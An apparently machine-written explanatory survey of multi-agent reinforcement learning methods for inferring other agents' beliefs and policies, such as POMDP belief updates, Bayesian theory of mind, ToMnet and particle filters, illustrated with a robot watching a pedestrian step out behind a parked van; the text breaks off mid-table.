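# Modelling other agents' beliefs and policies to predict and prevent harm in multi-agent reinforcement learning

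## Reinforcement learning among other agents: the basic ideas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car, a character in a simulation or a person. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, so it helps to predict their actions. Where people can get hurt, these predictions matter for safety as well as performance. One way to predict another agent's actions is to keep a model of that agent, which is an estimate of what it can see, what it believes and how it tends to act.

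One street scene can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb to cross the road while a car approaches from the far side of the van. The van blocks their view of each other (an *occlusion*), so neither the pedestrian nor the driver sees the other until very late. A delivery robot on the pavement can see both. The *ego agent* is the one whose decisions an engineer is designing. Here it is usually the robot, though it could also be a self-driving car.

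### Reward, policy and value

*Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) defines reinforcement learning as mapping situations to actions so as to maximise a reward signal. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. The robot's designer might set it at 100 for a completed delivery, −1 for every time step on the way, and −1,000 if the car hits the pedestrian. The robot tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The mathematics doesn't require the designer to include the −1,000 penalty, but without it the robot has no incentive to help prevent the collision.

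A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed, for example "if someone is on the road and a car is within 30 metres, sound the horn". The *value* of a policy is the total reward that an agent can expect from following it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it recursively, for an agent that can see the whole state of the world:

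V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The value of being in state s under policy π is the immediate reward for the action that π picks, plus the value of each possible next state s′, weighted by the probability T of ending up there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. A collision three steps ahead counts as about −857 in the robot's present calculation with γ = 0.95, but only −125 with γ = 0.5, so a lower γ makes the robot's choices depend less on distant outcomes. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discount as a 1 − γ chance that the whole run ends at each step, which gives the same sum.

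The formula relies on the *Markov property*, which means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A Markov decision process is a decision problem that has this property and in which the agent always knows the state.

### Hidden states and the belief update

The robot does not know the whole state. It can measure where the pedestrian is and how fast the car is moving, but no sensor reports whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, write it as a tuple of seven parts, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ). In the street they would be:

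- S, the states: every combination of positions and speeds, together with whether the pedestrian has noticed the car.
- A, the actions open to the robot: wait, roll on, sound the horn.
- T, the transition model: the probability of each next state given the present state and action, including how likely the pedestrian is to look up if the horn sounds.
- R, the reward for each transition.
- O, the observations that the robot can receive, such as "the pedestrian keeps walking" or "the pedestrian stops".
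- Z, the observation model: the probability of each observation given what has really happened.
- γ, the discount factor.

Since the state is hidden, the robot works from a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent needs to take its own uncertainty into account to act well. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the pedestrian being unaware of the car. If it kept only the most likely state, it would treat the pedestrian as aware and stay silent, even though a probability of 0.3 is enough reason to sound a horn.

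After each action a and observation o, the robot revises its old belief b into a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Kaelbling and colleagues derive the update for the case where the observation depends on the action and the resulting state:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

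The sum predicts the new state by carrying the old belief forward through the transition model. The factor Z corrects that prediction using what the robot has just seen. The division only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This example applies the rule to invented numbers. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the pedestrian is unaware of the car. In each time step an unaware pedestrian has a 0.2 chance of noticing it, so the prediction lowers "unaware" to 0.4 and raises "aware" to 0.6. Then the robot sees the pedestrian keep walking. An unaware pedestrian would do that with probability 0.9, an aware one with probability 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.36 for unaware and 0.18 for aware, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33. If the pedestrian is still walking one step later, the same calculation raises the probability of "unaware" to 0.77.

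If the model is right, this belief is all the robot needs to remember. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a *sufficient statistic* because no further detail about past actions and observations would give the robot more information about the present state. A policy in a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions, and its value is the discounted reward the agent can expect starting from a given belief. Rolling a metre forward to see the pedestrian's face takes time but provides information, and the policy's value accounts for both, so looking around needs no special category of action.

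Solving POMDPs takes a lot of computation. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that even POMDPs with a finite number of steps are PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects to find an efficient method that solves all of them. Working systems approximate, often with a *particle filter*, which represents a belief by many weighted guesses and reweights them after each observation.

### What changes when the others are agents too

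So far, the transition model T has included whatever the pedestrian and the car might do. A *partially observable stochastic game* extends the POMDP to several agents. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) uses a definition that keeps one set of states and one transition model, but the transitions depend on the actions of all the agents together, and each agent has its own actions, rewards and observation function. The separate observation functions matter most in the street, where the robot sees an approaching car while the pedestrian, in the same state of the world, sees the side of a van.

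A robot can go on treating the others as scenery. It then learns an averaged transition model, in effect

T_robot(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(others' actions | s) × T(s′ | s, a, others' actions)

and this works for as long as the others' policies stay put. Say that drivers give way to the robot nine times in ten while it is learning. Later they discover that it always stops for them, and they give way only half the time. The road and the brakes are the same as before, yet the robot's transition model is now wrong, because P has changed underneath it. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. When every agent is learning, each one is a moving target for the rest, and the guarantees that single-agent methods will settle on a good policy no longer hold.

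The other difficulty is that much of what drives the others' actions can't be observed directly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer distinguish a vehicle's physical state, which sensors measure well, from its driver's *internal state*, such as intentions and aggressiveness, which an observer can only infer. They class uncertainty about internal states as *epistemic*, meaning that more information can reduce it, as opposed to *aleatory* uncertainty, which no knowledge removes. Uncertainty about whether a pedestrian has noticed the car is epistemic, because watching for another second helps reduce it, while uncertainty about whether the pedestrian will stumble on the kerb is, for practical purposes, aleatory.

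### Types, theories of mind and agent models

Game theorists studied hidden internal states decades before roboticists did. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered players who do not know one another's payoffs, such as two competing firms that cannot see each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects about the first firm's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi assumed that chance draws each player from a population of possible *types*, where a type consists of a player's payoffs, resources and information. All players know the probabilities of the draw, but each sees only their own type. This single probability distribution replaces the infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. Assuming that all players know the distribution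 is a strong assumption, since a pedestrian and a robot who have never met, for example, have no obvious way to arrive at that shared knowledge.

The psychological root of this work is Premack and Woodruff's (1978) question of whether the chimpanzee has a *theory of mind*, meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions of behaviour. They also described a more limited ability, which they called empathy. An observer with empathy in this sense grasps what another individual is trying to do and predicts that it will do what the observer would do in its position, without inferring what it knows. In the street example, a robot with only this ability would work out that the pedestrian wants to cross, see the car from its own position, and predict that the pedestrian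 will wait. To predict correctly, it needs *perspective taking*, which means working out what the pedestrian can observe from where the pedestrian stands.

Computer scientists took up both ideas and also drew a good deal from chess and poker programs, where modelling other agents was usually called "opponent modelling". *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys this scattered work. It defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, its beliefs, or a label like "aggressive". In the work that builds on Harsanyi, a type now specifies an agent's behaviour completely, by giving the probability of each action after any history. Such a *policy type* could be a cautious or a reckless way of crossing the road.

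Albrecht and Stone also classify methods by their assumptions. Most early methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, so they did not need to track changes in it. Many also assumed that the modelling agent could observe the full state of the environment. Albrecht and Stone note that partial observability makes modelling much harder, because other agents may base their decisions on private observations that the modeller has to account for.

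The term "machine theory of mind" still has no agreed definition. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that earlier efforts each picked a technique first and so captured only part of the problem, and proposes a formal definition. According to Cuzzolin, Bayesian methods remain the mainstream way of handling uncertainty about other minds. Cuzzolin also argues for modelling minds rather than simply extrapolating movements, because extrapolation cannot explain why someone moves as they do, and reasoning about mental states might carry over to rare situations that the data barely cover. The second benefit is more a hope than a finding, since Cuzzolin concedes that it is an open question how a theory of mind built from observations could make up for a lack of them.

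### Three ways harm arises

The most familiar danger is that the ego agent hits someone. A self-driving car, for example, must get past a parked van without hitting a person who may step out. Sunberg and Kochenderfer observe that safety cannot be guaranteed in many traffic situations, because another road user can always force a collision, so engineers settle for making unsafe states unlikely. A car that crawls past every parked van is safe but too slow to be much use. Better predictions of what other people will do can ease this trade-off between safety and speed.

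Harm can also come from another agent's mistake while the ego agent is a *bystander*, not in danger itself but able to act. For example, a pedestrian may hold the *false belief* that the road is clear when a robot can see that it isn't. *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this situation. Agents with limited perception can hold false beliefs, and people often use their theory of mind to notice such errors in others and step in before anything happens. Ordinary collision avoidance doesn't help here, because the robot is not about to collide with anything. The robot has to compare the pedestrian's belief with its own, and it needs a reward that accounts for harm to others.

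In the remaining case, the ego agent's own actions mislead someone. The robot might pull up at the kerb, which the pedestrian takes as a sign that it is safe to cross, or park where it blocks the driver's last clear view of the gap behind the van. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title phrase for changes in others' knowledge or beliefs that an agent causes but its objective doesn't mention. One of its examples is a driver, human or automated, who hits a cyclist because the driver doesn't know the cyclist is there. Common reward functions depend on the physical state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs, so a robot trained on one is penalised for misleading a pedestrian only if this leads to physical harm that the reward happens to count. Klassen and colleagues suspect that epistemic side effects may be harder to avoid than physical damage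 such as broken vases, because beliefs are largely unobservable.

A robot could do harm in two of these ways at once by blocking the driver's view and then failing to warn the pedestrian.

### From observation to action

A system that prevents such harm by modelling others observes them, infers their beliefs and policies, predicts their actions, judges the danger and then acts. The robot observes positions, speeds and where the pedestrian is facing. From these it infers what the pedestrian believes about the road, and from the pedestrian's behaviour so far it infers a policy, perhaps that of someone careful or someone in a hurry. It uses the belief and policy together to predict the next action. With the earlier numbers, the robot assigns a probability of 0.67 to the pedestrian being unaware of the car. Unaware pedestrians keep walking with probability 0.9 and aware ones with probability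 0.3, so the chance of another step into the road is about 0.7, ignoring the chance that the pedestrian notices the car in the meantime. If the car would fail to stop in half of those cases, the risk of a collision is 0.35, and with a reward of −1,000 for a collision, the expected loss is 350. Sounding a horn loses almost no reward by comparison, provided that it makes the pedestrian step back rather than freeze in the lane.

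The steps in the list are not independent. To infer the pedestrian's belief, the robot first had to assume the pedestrian's policy, given by the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose instead that the pedestrian is reckless and would keep walking with probability 0.8 even after noticing the car. The same observation then raises the robot's belief in "unaware" from 0.40 to only 0.43, instead of 0.67. An unaware pedestrian and a reckless one can look identical to the robot, and a warning is likely to help only the unaware one.

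## Inferring what another agent can see and believes

Knowing whether a pedestrian could have seen the car helps a robot tell an unaware pedestrian from a reckless one. The robot can compute which parts of the street are visible from where the pedestrian stands, estimate what the pedestrian observes there, update a separate estimate of what the pedestrian believes, and compare that with its own belief.

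### From line of sight to belief

What an agent can see depends mostly on geometry. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) computes it as an *isovist*, the polygon of all the points an agent could see from its position by looking all the way round. Suppose the van sticks out 2 metres from the kerb, the car drives along a line 3.5 metres from the kerb, and the pedestrian stands 1 metre past the end of the van. From the kerb, the pedestrian can see only 1.75 metres up the car's path before the van's corner blocks the view. The visible distance is 2.5 metres from a point 1 metre into the road, and 16 metres from a point 1.9 metres into the road. A car at 30 km/h covers those 16 metres in just under two seconds.

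The robot then applies Bayes' rule as if it were the pedestrian. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's notation, the agent's new belief in a possible world y is

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

where x_t is the agent's position and o_t is what it observes from there. Say the pedestrian starts with a probability of 0.1 that a car is coming. At the kerb the pedestrian sees the side of a van, and would see the same thing with or without a car behind it. The two likelihoods are equal, so the pedestrian's belief stays at its prior of 0.1. The robot can see the car, and its own belief is close to 1. By comparing the two numbers, the robot can detect the pedestrian's false belief before the pedestrian has taken a single step.

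Even when the pedestrian is far enough out to see the car, the robot can't be sure they have noticed it, because people miss things in plain view. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum allow for this with a small probability ν of an ambiguous observation, as if the agent had failed to notice something visible. If pedestrians overlook a visible car one time in five, the robot has to assign probability 0.8 to this pedestrian now knowing about the car and 0.2 to them not knowing. Looking and missing the car can be worse than not looking, because a pedestrian who takes the glance as evidence of an empty road will lower their own probability of a car from 0.1 to about 0.02.

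### Evidence that someone has looked

An isovist covers every direction, including those a pedestrian isn't facing. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) uses head orientation as evidence of what a pedestrian has seen. Its model runs in a car approaching someone who is about to cross. One yes-or-no variable represents whether the pedestrian sees the car now, based on evidence from eight classifiers, each trained on a different head direction. A second represents whether the pedestrian has seen the car at any time so far. The model combines the second variable with the pedestrian's distance to the kerb and how close the pedestrian and car would pass if neither changed speed, and estimates the probability that the pedestrian will stop walking.

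Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 staged recordings of four pedestrians, predicting positions about one second ahead. For pedestrians who saw the car and stopped, the average error was up to 39 centimetres smaller than with the same motion model without context. An error of 30 centimetres can be enough to wrongly place a pedestrian inside or outside the car's path.

Adding context did not improve predictions for the pedestrians in most danger, those who walked into the car's path without seeing it. Kooij and colleagues also scored how much probability each model gave to the pedestrian's true position, on a log scale where higher is better. For pedestrians who saw the car and stopped, the full model scored −0.33 and the model without context −1.26. For those who kept walking without seeing the car, the full model did worse, at −0.48 against −0.33. Some head images were ambiguous,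 so the full model gave some probability to these pedestrians having seen the car and stopping. With hand-labelled head directions it scored −0.32, about the same as the model without context. This makes sense because a model without context already predicts that a walking pedestrian will keep walking. In these recordings, knowing what people had seen mainly helped to predict who would stop. A robot deciding whether to shout a warning also needs to know why a pedestrian is still walking, and the same variable can help it infer that.

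Later models kept this basic design. *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019) extended it to other targets that switch between ways of moving. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) combined the driver's awareness of the pedestrian and the pedestrian's awareness of the vehicle in a single network. Such a network would suit the robot on the pavement, which has to track two people who can't see each other.

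Eye direction should be better evidence than head direction, because people's eyes usually turn before their heads do. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, compared the two in virtual reality, tracking participants' heads and eyes as they crossed in front of automated shuttles. A neural network predicted where each person would be two seconds later. Without gaze or head data, its average error was 23.9 centimetres. Adding head direction cut this error by 3.0%, and adding eye direction instead cut it by 4.0%. Adding both eye direction and details of the situation, such as the shuttle's angle of approach and whether it was yielding, cut it by 8.5%.

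Tracking people's eyes instead of their heads makes the predictions about a quarter of a centimetre more accurate, which is a small gain given how hard it is to track eyes on a real street. Li and colleagues also tried a simple label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle, which is close to what Kooij and colleagues' model tries to infer, but the label made the predictions slightly worse.

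Head direction can also mislead. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) cautions that looking behaviour varies widely with the pedestrian's position and the scene's layout, and recommends adding clues such as posture. None of these clues shows whether the pedestrian has noticed the car, since a pedestrian can face it while thinking about something else or hear it coming without turning round.

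### Working backwards from actions

Kooij and colleagues' model also learned something from how people walked. When a pedestrian neared the kerb without slowing down, the model lowered its probability that the pedestrian had seen the car. *Bayesian theory of mind* is a general method for this kind of reasoning from actions back to beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write it for a single action as

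Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The observer wants to know the left side, which is the probability of the agent's beliefs B, desires D and percept P, and of the situation S, given the action A. The last factor on the right is the observer's prior. Two factors are the forward steps from before: Pr(P | S) is the line-of-sight calculation, and Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the update from the agent's old belief B₀ to its new belief B₁. The new factor is Pr(A | B₁, D), the probability that an agent with this belief and these desires would act this way.

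Baker and colleagues calculate that factor by assuming that the agent plans roughly rationally. They treat it as solving its own POMDP and choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value). The agent is therefore more likely to choose better actions but sometimes errs, and a higher β means fewer errors.

The calculation for the street uses invented numbers. Crossing now is worth 4 points to the pedestrian, or 20 if they are hurrying to catch a bus. A coming car subtracts 20 points from the value of crossing, waiting is worth 0, and β is 0.2. An aware pedestrian is certain that a car is coming, and an unaware one gives it a probability of 0.1. Before the pedestrian steps out, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the pedestrian being aware and 0.1 to their being in a hurry.

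| Pedestrian | Robot's prior | Chance of stepping out | Robot's belief after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, no hurry | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Unaware, in a hurry | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Aware, no hurry | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Aware, in a hurry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The step raises the probability of "unaware" from 0.50 to 0.88. If a bus were waiting across the road and the robot had assumed a 0.5 chance that the person was in a hurry, the same step would raise the probability of "unaware" only to 0.74.

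The inference therefore depends heavily on what the robot assumes about the pedestrian's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call the problem ill-posed, since many combinations of belief and desire explain the same behaviour. In their example, a man walking to a closed library may think it is open, or he may know it is closed and only want to use the night drop box.

A longer series of actions narrows the possibilities. In both Baker papers, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't in the scene. In the 2011 experiment, participants rated the student's desires and earlier beliefs on 7-point scales. The full model matched their ratings substantially better than two reduced versions.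 One of these assumed that the student always knew where every truck was, which is the same mistake a robot makes when it assumes that a pedestrian knows whatever the robot knows.

These experiments tested how closely the model's inferences matched those of human observers. The student was an animated figure with no real beliefs, so the results provide a lot of evidence about how people infer mental states, but very little about how often they, or the model, would be right about an actual pedestrian. The assumption of rationality has limits even in this small world, since five of the 78 scenes in the 2011 study contained paths that no belief or desire in the model could justify, because a more efficient route was always available.

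### Observers that learn

Baker and colleagues specified the planning and visibility rules by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents' behaviour without such rules. One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

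Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which an object moves while Sally is away and a child has to work out where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees the blue object it is trying to reach but must first walk to another square. When it gets there, the objects on the grid sometimes swap places. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself, so it can't see a swap more than two squares away. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others.

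ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including every swap. It still predicted correctly that an agent would return to where it had last seen the blue object if the swap happened out of the agent's sight, even when the training episodes contained no swaps. But ToMnet didn't learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect their behaviour. On the street, a model with the same flaw would predict that the pedestrian would act partly as if they knew about a car behind a van.

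ToMnet only watched other agents, whereas Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied whether an agent could learn perspective taking while pursuing its own reward. They adapted an experiment in which subordinate chimpanzees took food that a dominant one couldn't see. Their agent received 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's view, lost 1,000 for eating food inside it, and lost 0.1 per time step. After training for 20 million steps, the best version took the unseen food in 93.4% of cases and left the seen food alone in 99.3%.

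The result depended on how the agent saw and moved. The successful version did both relative to its own body. When Labash and colleagues kept its vision the same but made it move by compass direction, it took only 32.6% of the unseen food. They also doubt that even the best version reconstructed the other agent's view. The grid it trained on had no obstacles like the parked van, so it could work out whether the dominant agent saw the food from the food's position and that agent's position and orientation.

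Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025), in *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, do try to reconstruct the other's view. Their robot first learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how its observations change as it moves. To estimate a person's belief, it imagines moving to where the person is and takes the belief it would have there:

b̃ = Φ(b, x̂, M)

Here b is the robot's own belief, x̂ is the person's position as the robot sees it, and M is the world model. The *perspective-shift operator* Φ stands for the imagined journey.

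The robot had to follow a person to an unknown goal on a 9 × 9 grid while seeing only 5 × 5 squares at a time. The world model was trained on 3,000 episodes, half with random movement and half from an expert planner. Policies that received the estimated belief earned substantially more reward than policies that received random noise in its place. However, noise is a weak baseline. A second copy of the robot's own belief would have been a fairer one, because it would have tested whether the improvement came from the change of perspective.

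The imagined views also misplaced walls and included goals that weren't there. The method assumes that others sense the world as the robot does. A delivery robot with a camera at knee height might imagine standing beside the pedestrian, see the car's wheels under the van, and conclude that the pedestrian could see them too.

### Using a language model to build the inference

All these methods need a designer to decide in advance what there is to have beliefs about. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave that to a language model. Given a story and a question, the language model chooses the relevant variables, proposes a few possible values for each, and estimates the conditional probabilities. Bayes' rule then combines them, much as in Baker and colleagues' formula. AutoToM rates each candidate model by

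U = −H − α × n

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, n is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the price of adding one. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable or goes back one more time step.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. AutoToM's initial model contained only the state of the roses, Kavya's observation and her belief, and gave a probability of 0.5 that she thought the roses were fresh. AutoToM then added her goal and action, which let it use the fact that she had started arranging those roses into a bouquet.

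AutoToM answered 80.9% of the questions across five benchmarks correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. Versions with variables that Zhang and colleagues chose by hand reached 82.7%, so automating the choice reduced accuracy only slightly. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the gain over a current one may well be smaller.

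AutoToM's scoring rule is a concern for a robot on a street because it favors models that give confident answers, which can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable or misjudges the probabilities of similar hypotheses. It also makes several calls to a language model for each question, which may take too long when a car is two seconds away.

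### Beliefs without labels

Checking these inferences requires knowing what the other agent believed, which nobody can observe directly. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues got round this problem by training their simulated agents to report where they thought each object was, and then training ToMnet to predict the reports. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of access to beliefs cannot be relied on in the real world. Even in the simulator, the reports did not influence the agents' actions, so an agent could in principle have reported one belief and acted on another.

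Kooij and colleagues could not directly observe whether real pedestrians had seen the vehicle, so they labelled a pedestrian as seeing it whenever the head pointed within 45 degrees of the camera, a threshold they suggested future studies of people could improve. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the model predicts where people walk, not how well it infers what they knew.

A 2013 study by Hamaoka and colleagues, which Kooij and colleagues describe, comes closest to directly measuring what pedestrians notice. Pedestrians at a crosswalk wore sensors that recorded their head turns, and pressed a button when they recognised an approaching vehicle. The button presses distinguish noticing a vehicle from just looking, though the task probably made people watch for cars more carefully than usual.

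## Inferring which policy another agent follows

Two pedestrians with the same belief can act differently. Suppose both reach the kerb beside the van, see only its side, and assign a probability of 0.1 to a car coming. Crossing now is worth 4 points to each. The bolder one counts meeting a car as a loss of 20 points, expects 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2 points from crossing, and walks on. The more careful one counts it as a loss of 60, expects −2, and stops to look round the van. A robot that knew their shared belief exactly still couldn't tell which was about to step into the road, so it also has to infer each pedestrian's policy, mostly from what they have done so far.

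### Updating a belief over types

*Type-based reasoning* starts from a short list of candidate policies. As Albrecht and Stone describe it, the modelling agent gives each type a prior probability and applies Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

new P(type) ∝ old P(type) × P(observed action | type)

Suppose a cautious pedestrian beside the van moves toward the kerb with probability 0.2 in each time step, and a reckless one with probability 0.8. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each type. After the pedestrian moves once, the robot multiplies each type's probability by the chance that type would move, which gives 0.1 for cautious and 0.4 for reckless, and rescales these to 0.20 and 0.80. A second move raises the probability of reckless to 0.94. The robot can now predict the next step by averaging over the types, so the probability that the pedestrian moves again is 0.94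 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76.

Each move multiplies the odds of "reckless" by four, and each pause divides them by four. One pause after those two moves would return the probability of "reckless" to 0.80. In such a short encounter, the prior matters about as much as the evidence. If the robot had assumed only one pedestrian in twenty is reckless, the same two moves would have raised the probability to only 0.46.

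The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 also depend on what the pedestrian believes. A cautious pedestrian who looked up the road but missed the car might move on with probability 0.6, because the road seems clear. After two moves, the probability that the pedestrian is reckless would then be only 0.64.

Albrecht and Stone point out that an agent with a list of types can make good predictions after only a few observations if the list contains the true type or one close to it, whereas learning a new model from scratch can take many. Designers can write the types by hand, reuse models from earlier encounters, or generate them automatically from the task. Albrecht and Stone also describe a grid-world pursuit experiment in which an agent did well even when its teammates' true types were missing from its list, as long as the list included similar ones. Behaviour that resembles nothing on the list is harder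 to handle and is discussed in a later section.

Giving a possible action a probability of exactly zero is dangerous. If a designer assumes that cautious pedestrians never run, a single running step permanently rules out "cautious", even if the pedestrian was only chasing a hat. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players' predictions of one another become arbitrarily accurate over repeated play, provided that their beliefs give some probability to everything that can happen.

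The number of possible type combinations grows exponentially with the number of people, so five people with four possible types each already have 4⁵ = 1,024. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) treats the combination as the hidden part of a POMDP's state and keeps an independent belief about each agent, so the planner stores 20 probabilities instead of 1,024. These independent beliefs can't represent dependencies between people, such as two friends who will cross together or not at all.

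The update also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a simulated vehicle applies the same rule to a crossing pedestrian, and the result is used by a safety filter that can override the vehicle's planned action. The simulated pedestrian, acting as an opponent, learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle's belief close to uniform, which few real pedestrians have a reason to do.

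### Traits on a continuous scale

Most people fall somewhere between cautious and reckless. A continuous trait can capture that range, but the agent can then no longer list every possibility. Sunberg and Kochenderfer handle this with a particle filter. In their simulated freeway traffic, eight numbers describe each driver. A timid driver wants to travel at 27.8 m/s and stay 2 seconds behind the car in front, while an aggressive one wants 38.9 m/s and 1 second. Another number, politeness, measures how much a driver considering a lane change cares about slowing others down.

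Each particle is one guess at a driver's traits. Every 0.75 seconds, the filter draws particles in proportion to their weights and simulates what a driver with those traits would do next, adding random noise. It then compares the simulated speed with the observed one and gives more weight to particles whose speeds were closer. A particle that put the car in the wrong lane gets 5% of the weight it would otherwise get. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used 5,000 particles per car to estimate all eight traits, and 2,000 when they assumed that a single "aggressiveness" value determined the rest.

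How well a filter can infer a driver's policy depends on whether traits are correlated across drivers. Desired speed is easy to observe, but politeness shows only when a driver has a chance to be polite. If fast drivers are also impolite, observing their speed is enough. If the traits are independent, a lot of uncertainty about politeness remains however long the filter tracks speed. Similarly, a pedestrian's walking pace is easy to measure, but it helps predict their willingness to step in front of a car only if the two are correlated in real people. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied the correlation themselves, so their simulations don't show how strong it is in reality.

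*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) simplifies the problem by estimating only two numbers for each driver, the desired speed and how erratically the driver behaves. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) starts from recorded human driving, applies a particle filter to one person at a time, and combines the results into a distribution over drivers. A robot could use such a distribution as its prior for someone it has not encountered before.

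A method can also combine discrete and continuous descriptions. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) assigns a probability to each of several intents and, within each intent, to each of several ways of moving. It fixes the parameters of those movements in advance and updates only the probabilities during driving.

### Training a network to infer traits

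A particle filter needs a model of drivers that it can run forward, whereas a neural network can learn from examples how traits show up in behaviour. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, tested this on a simulated car turning right out of a side road into dense traffic. Half of the other drivers were conservative and would yield, and half were aggressive and would not. The main clue was how much drivers closed the gap to the vehicle ahead when they noticed the turning car. Conservative drivers shrank the gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive ones to between 0.4 and 0.7. Anything from 0.5 to 0.7 was equally likely from either type.

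Reinforcement learning alone has trouble picking up such a faint clue from occasional rewards. Ma and colleagues added an *auxiliary task*, an extra prediction that a system learns alongside its main task. Each driver's type is available in the simulator, so a second network can learn to predict it from labelled examples and pass its estimate to the driving policy. The best arrangement raised the success rate by 140% for one network design and by 70% for another, but the final system still completed only about 30% of its turns. In most failures the car waited because the traffic left no safe gap, and it rarely crashed.

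*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a four-way intersection with pedestrians. The ego car starts at a stop sign and has to turn left across traffic that has no stop sign. Each simulated driver is aggressive or conservative with equal probability. Conservative drivers yield with probability 0.9 and aggressive ones with probability 0.1, so the network has to infer both a driver's lasting trait and whether the driver intends to yield in this encounter.

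The visible differences are again small. Aggressive drivers who won't yield aim for about 9.0 m/s and keep a minimum distance of 4.5 to 7.5 metres from the car ahead. Conservative drivers who will yield aim for about 8.4 m/s and keep 6 to 9 metres. The ego car chooses a target speed of 0, 1 or 4.5 m/s. Its reward is 2 for completing the turn and -2 for a collision, plus a small amount for moving quickly. A separate check makes the car brake hard if anything gets too close.

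Li and colleagues compared five ways of joining the inference network to the policy. In some, the policy trains on the drivers' true traits and intentions, and in others it trains on inferred ones, but in testing all five had to use inferred ones. They also differ in whether the two networks share an *encoder* (the part that condenses each road user's recent movements into a list of numbers) and in whether training reduces two separate measures of error or one combined measure.

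| Version | What the policy receives in training | Encoder | Measure of error |
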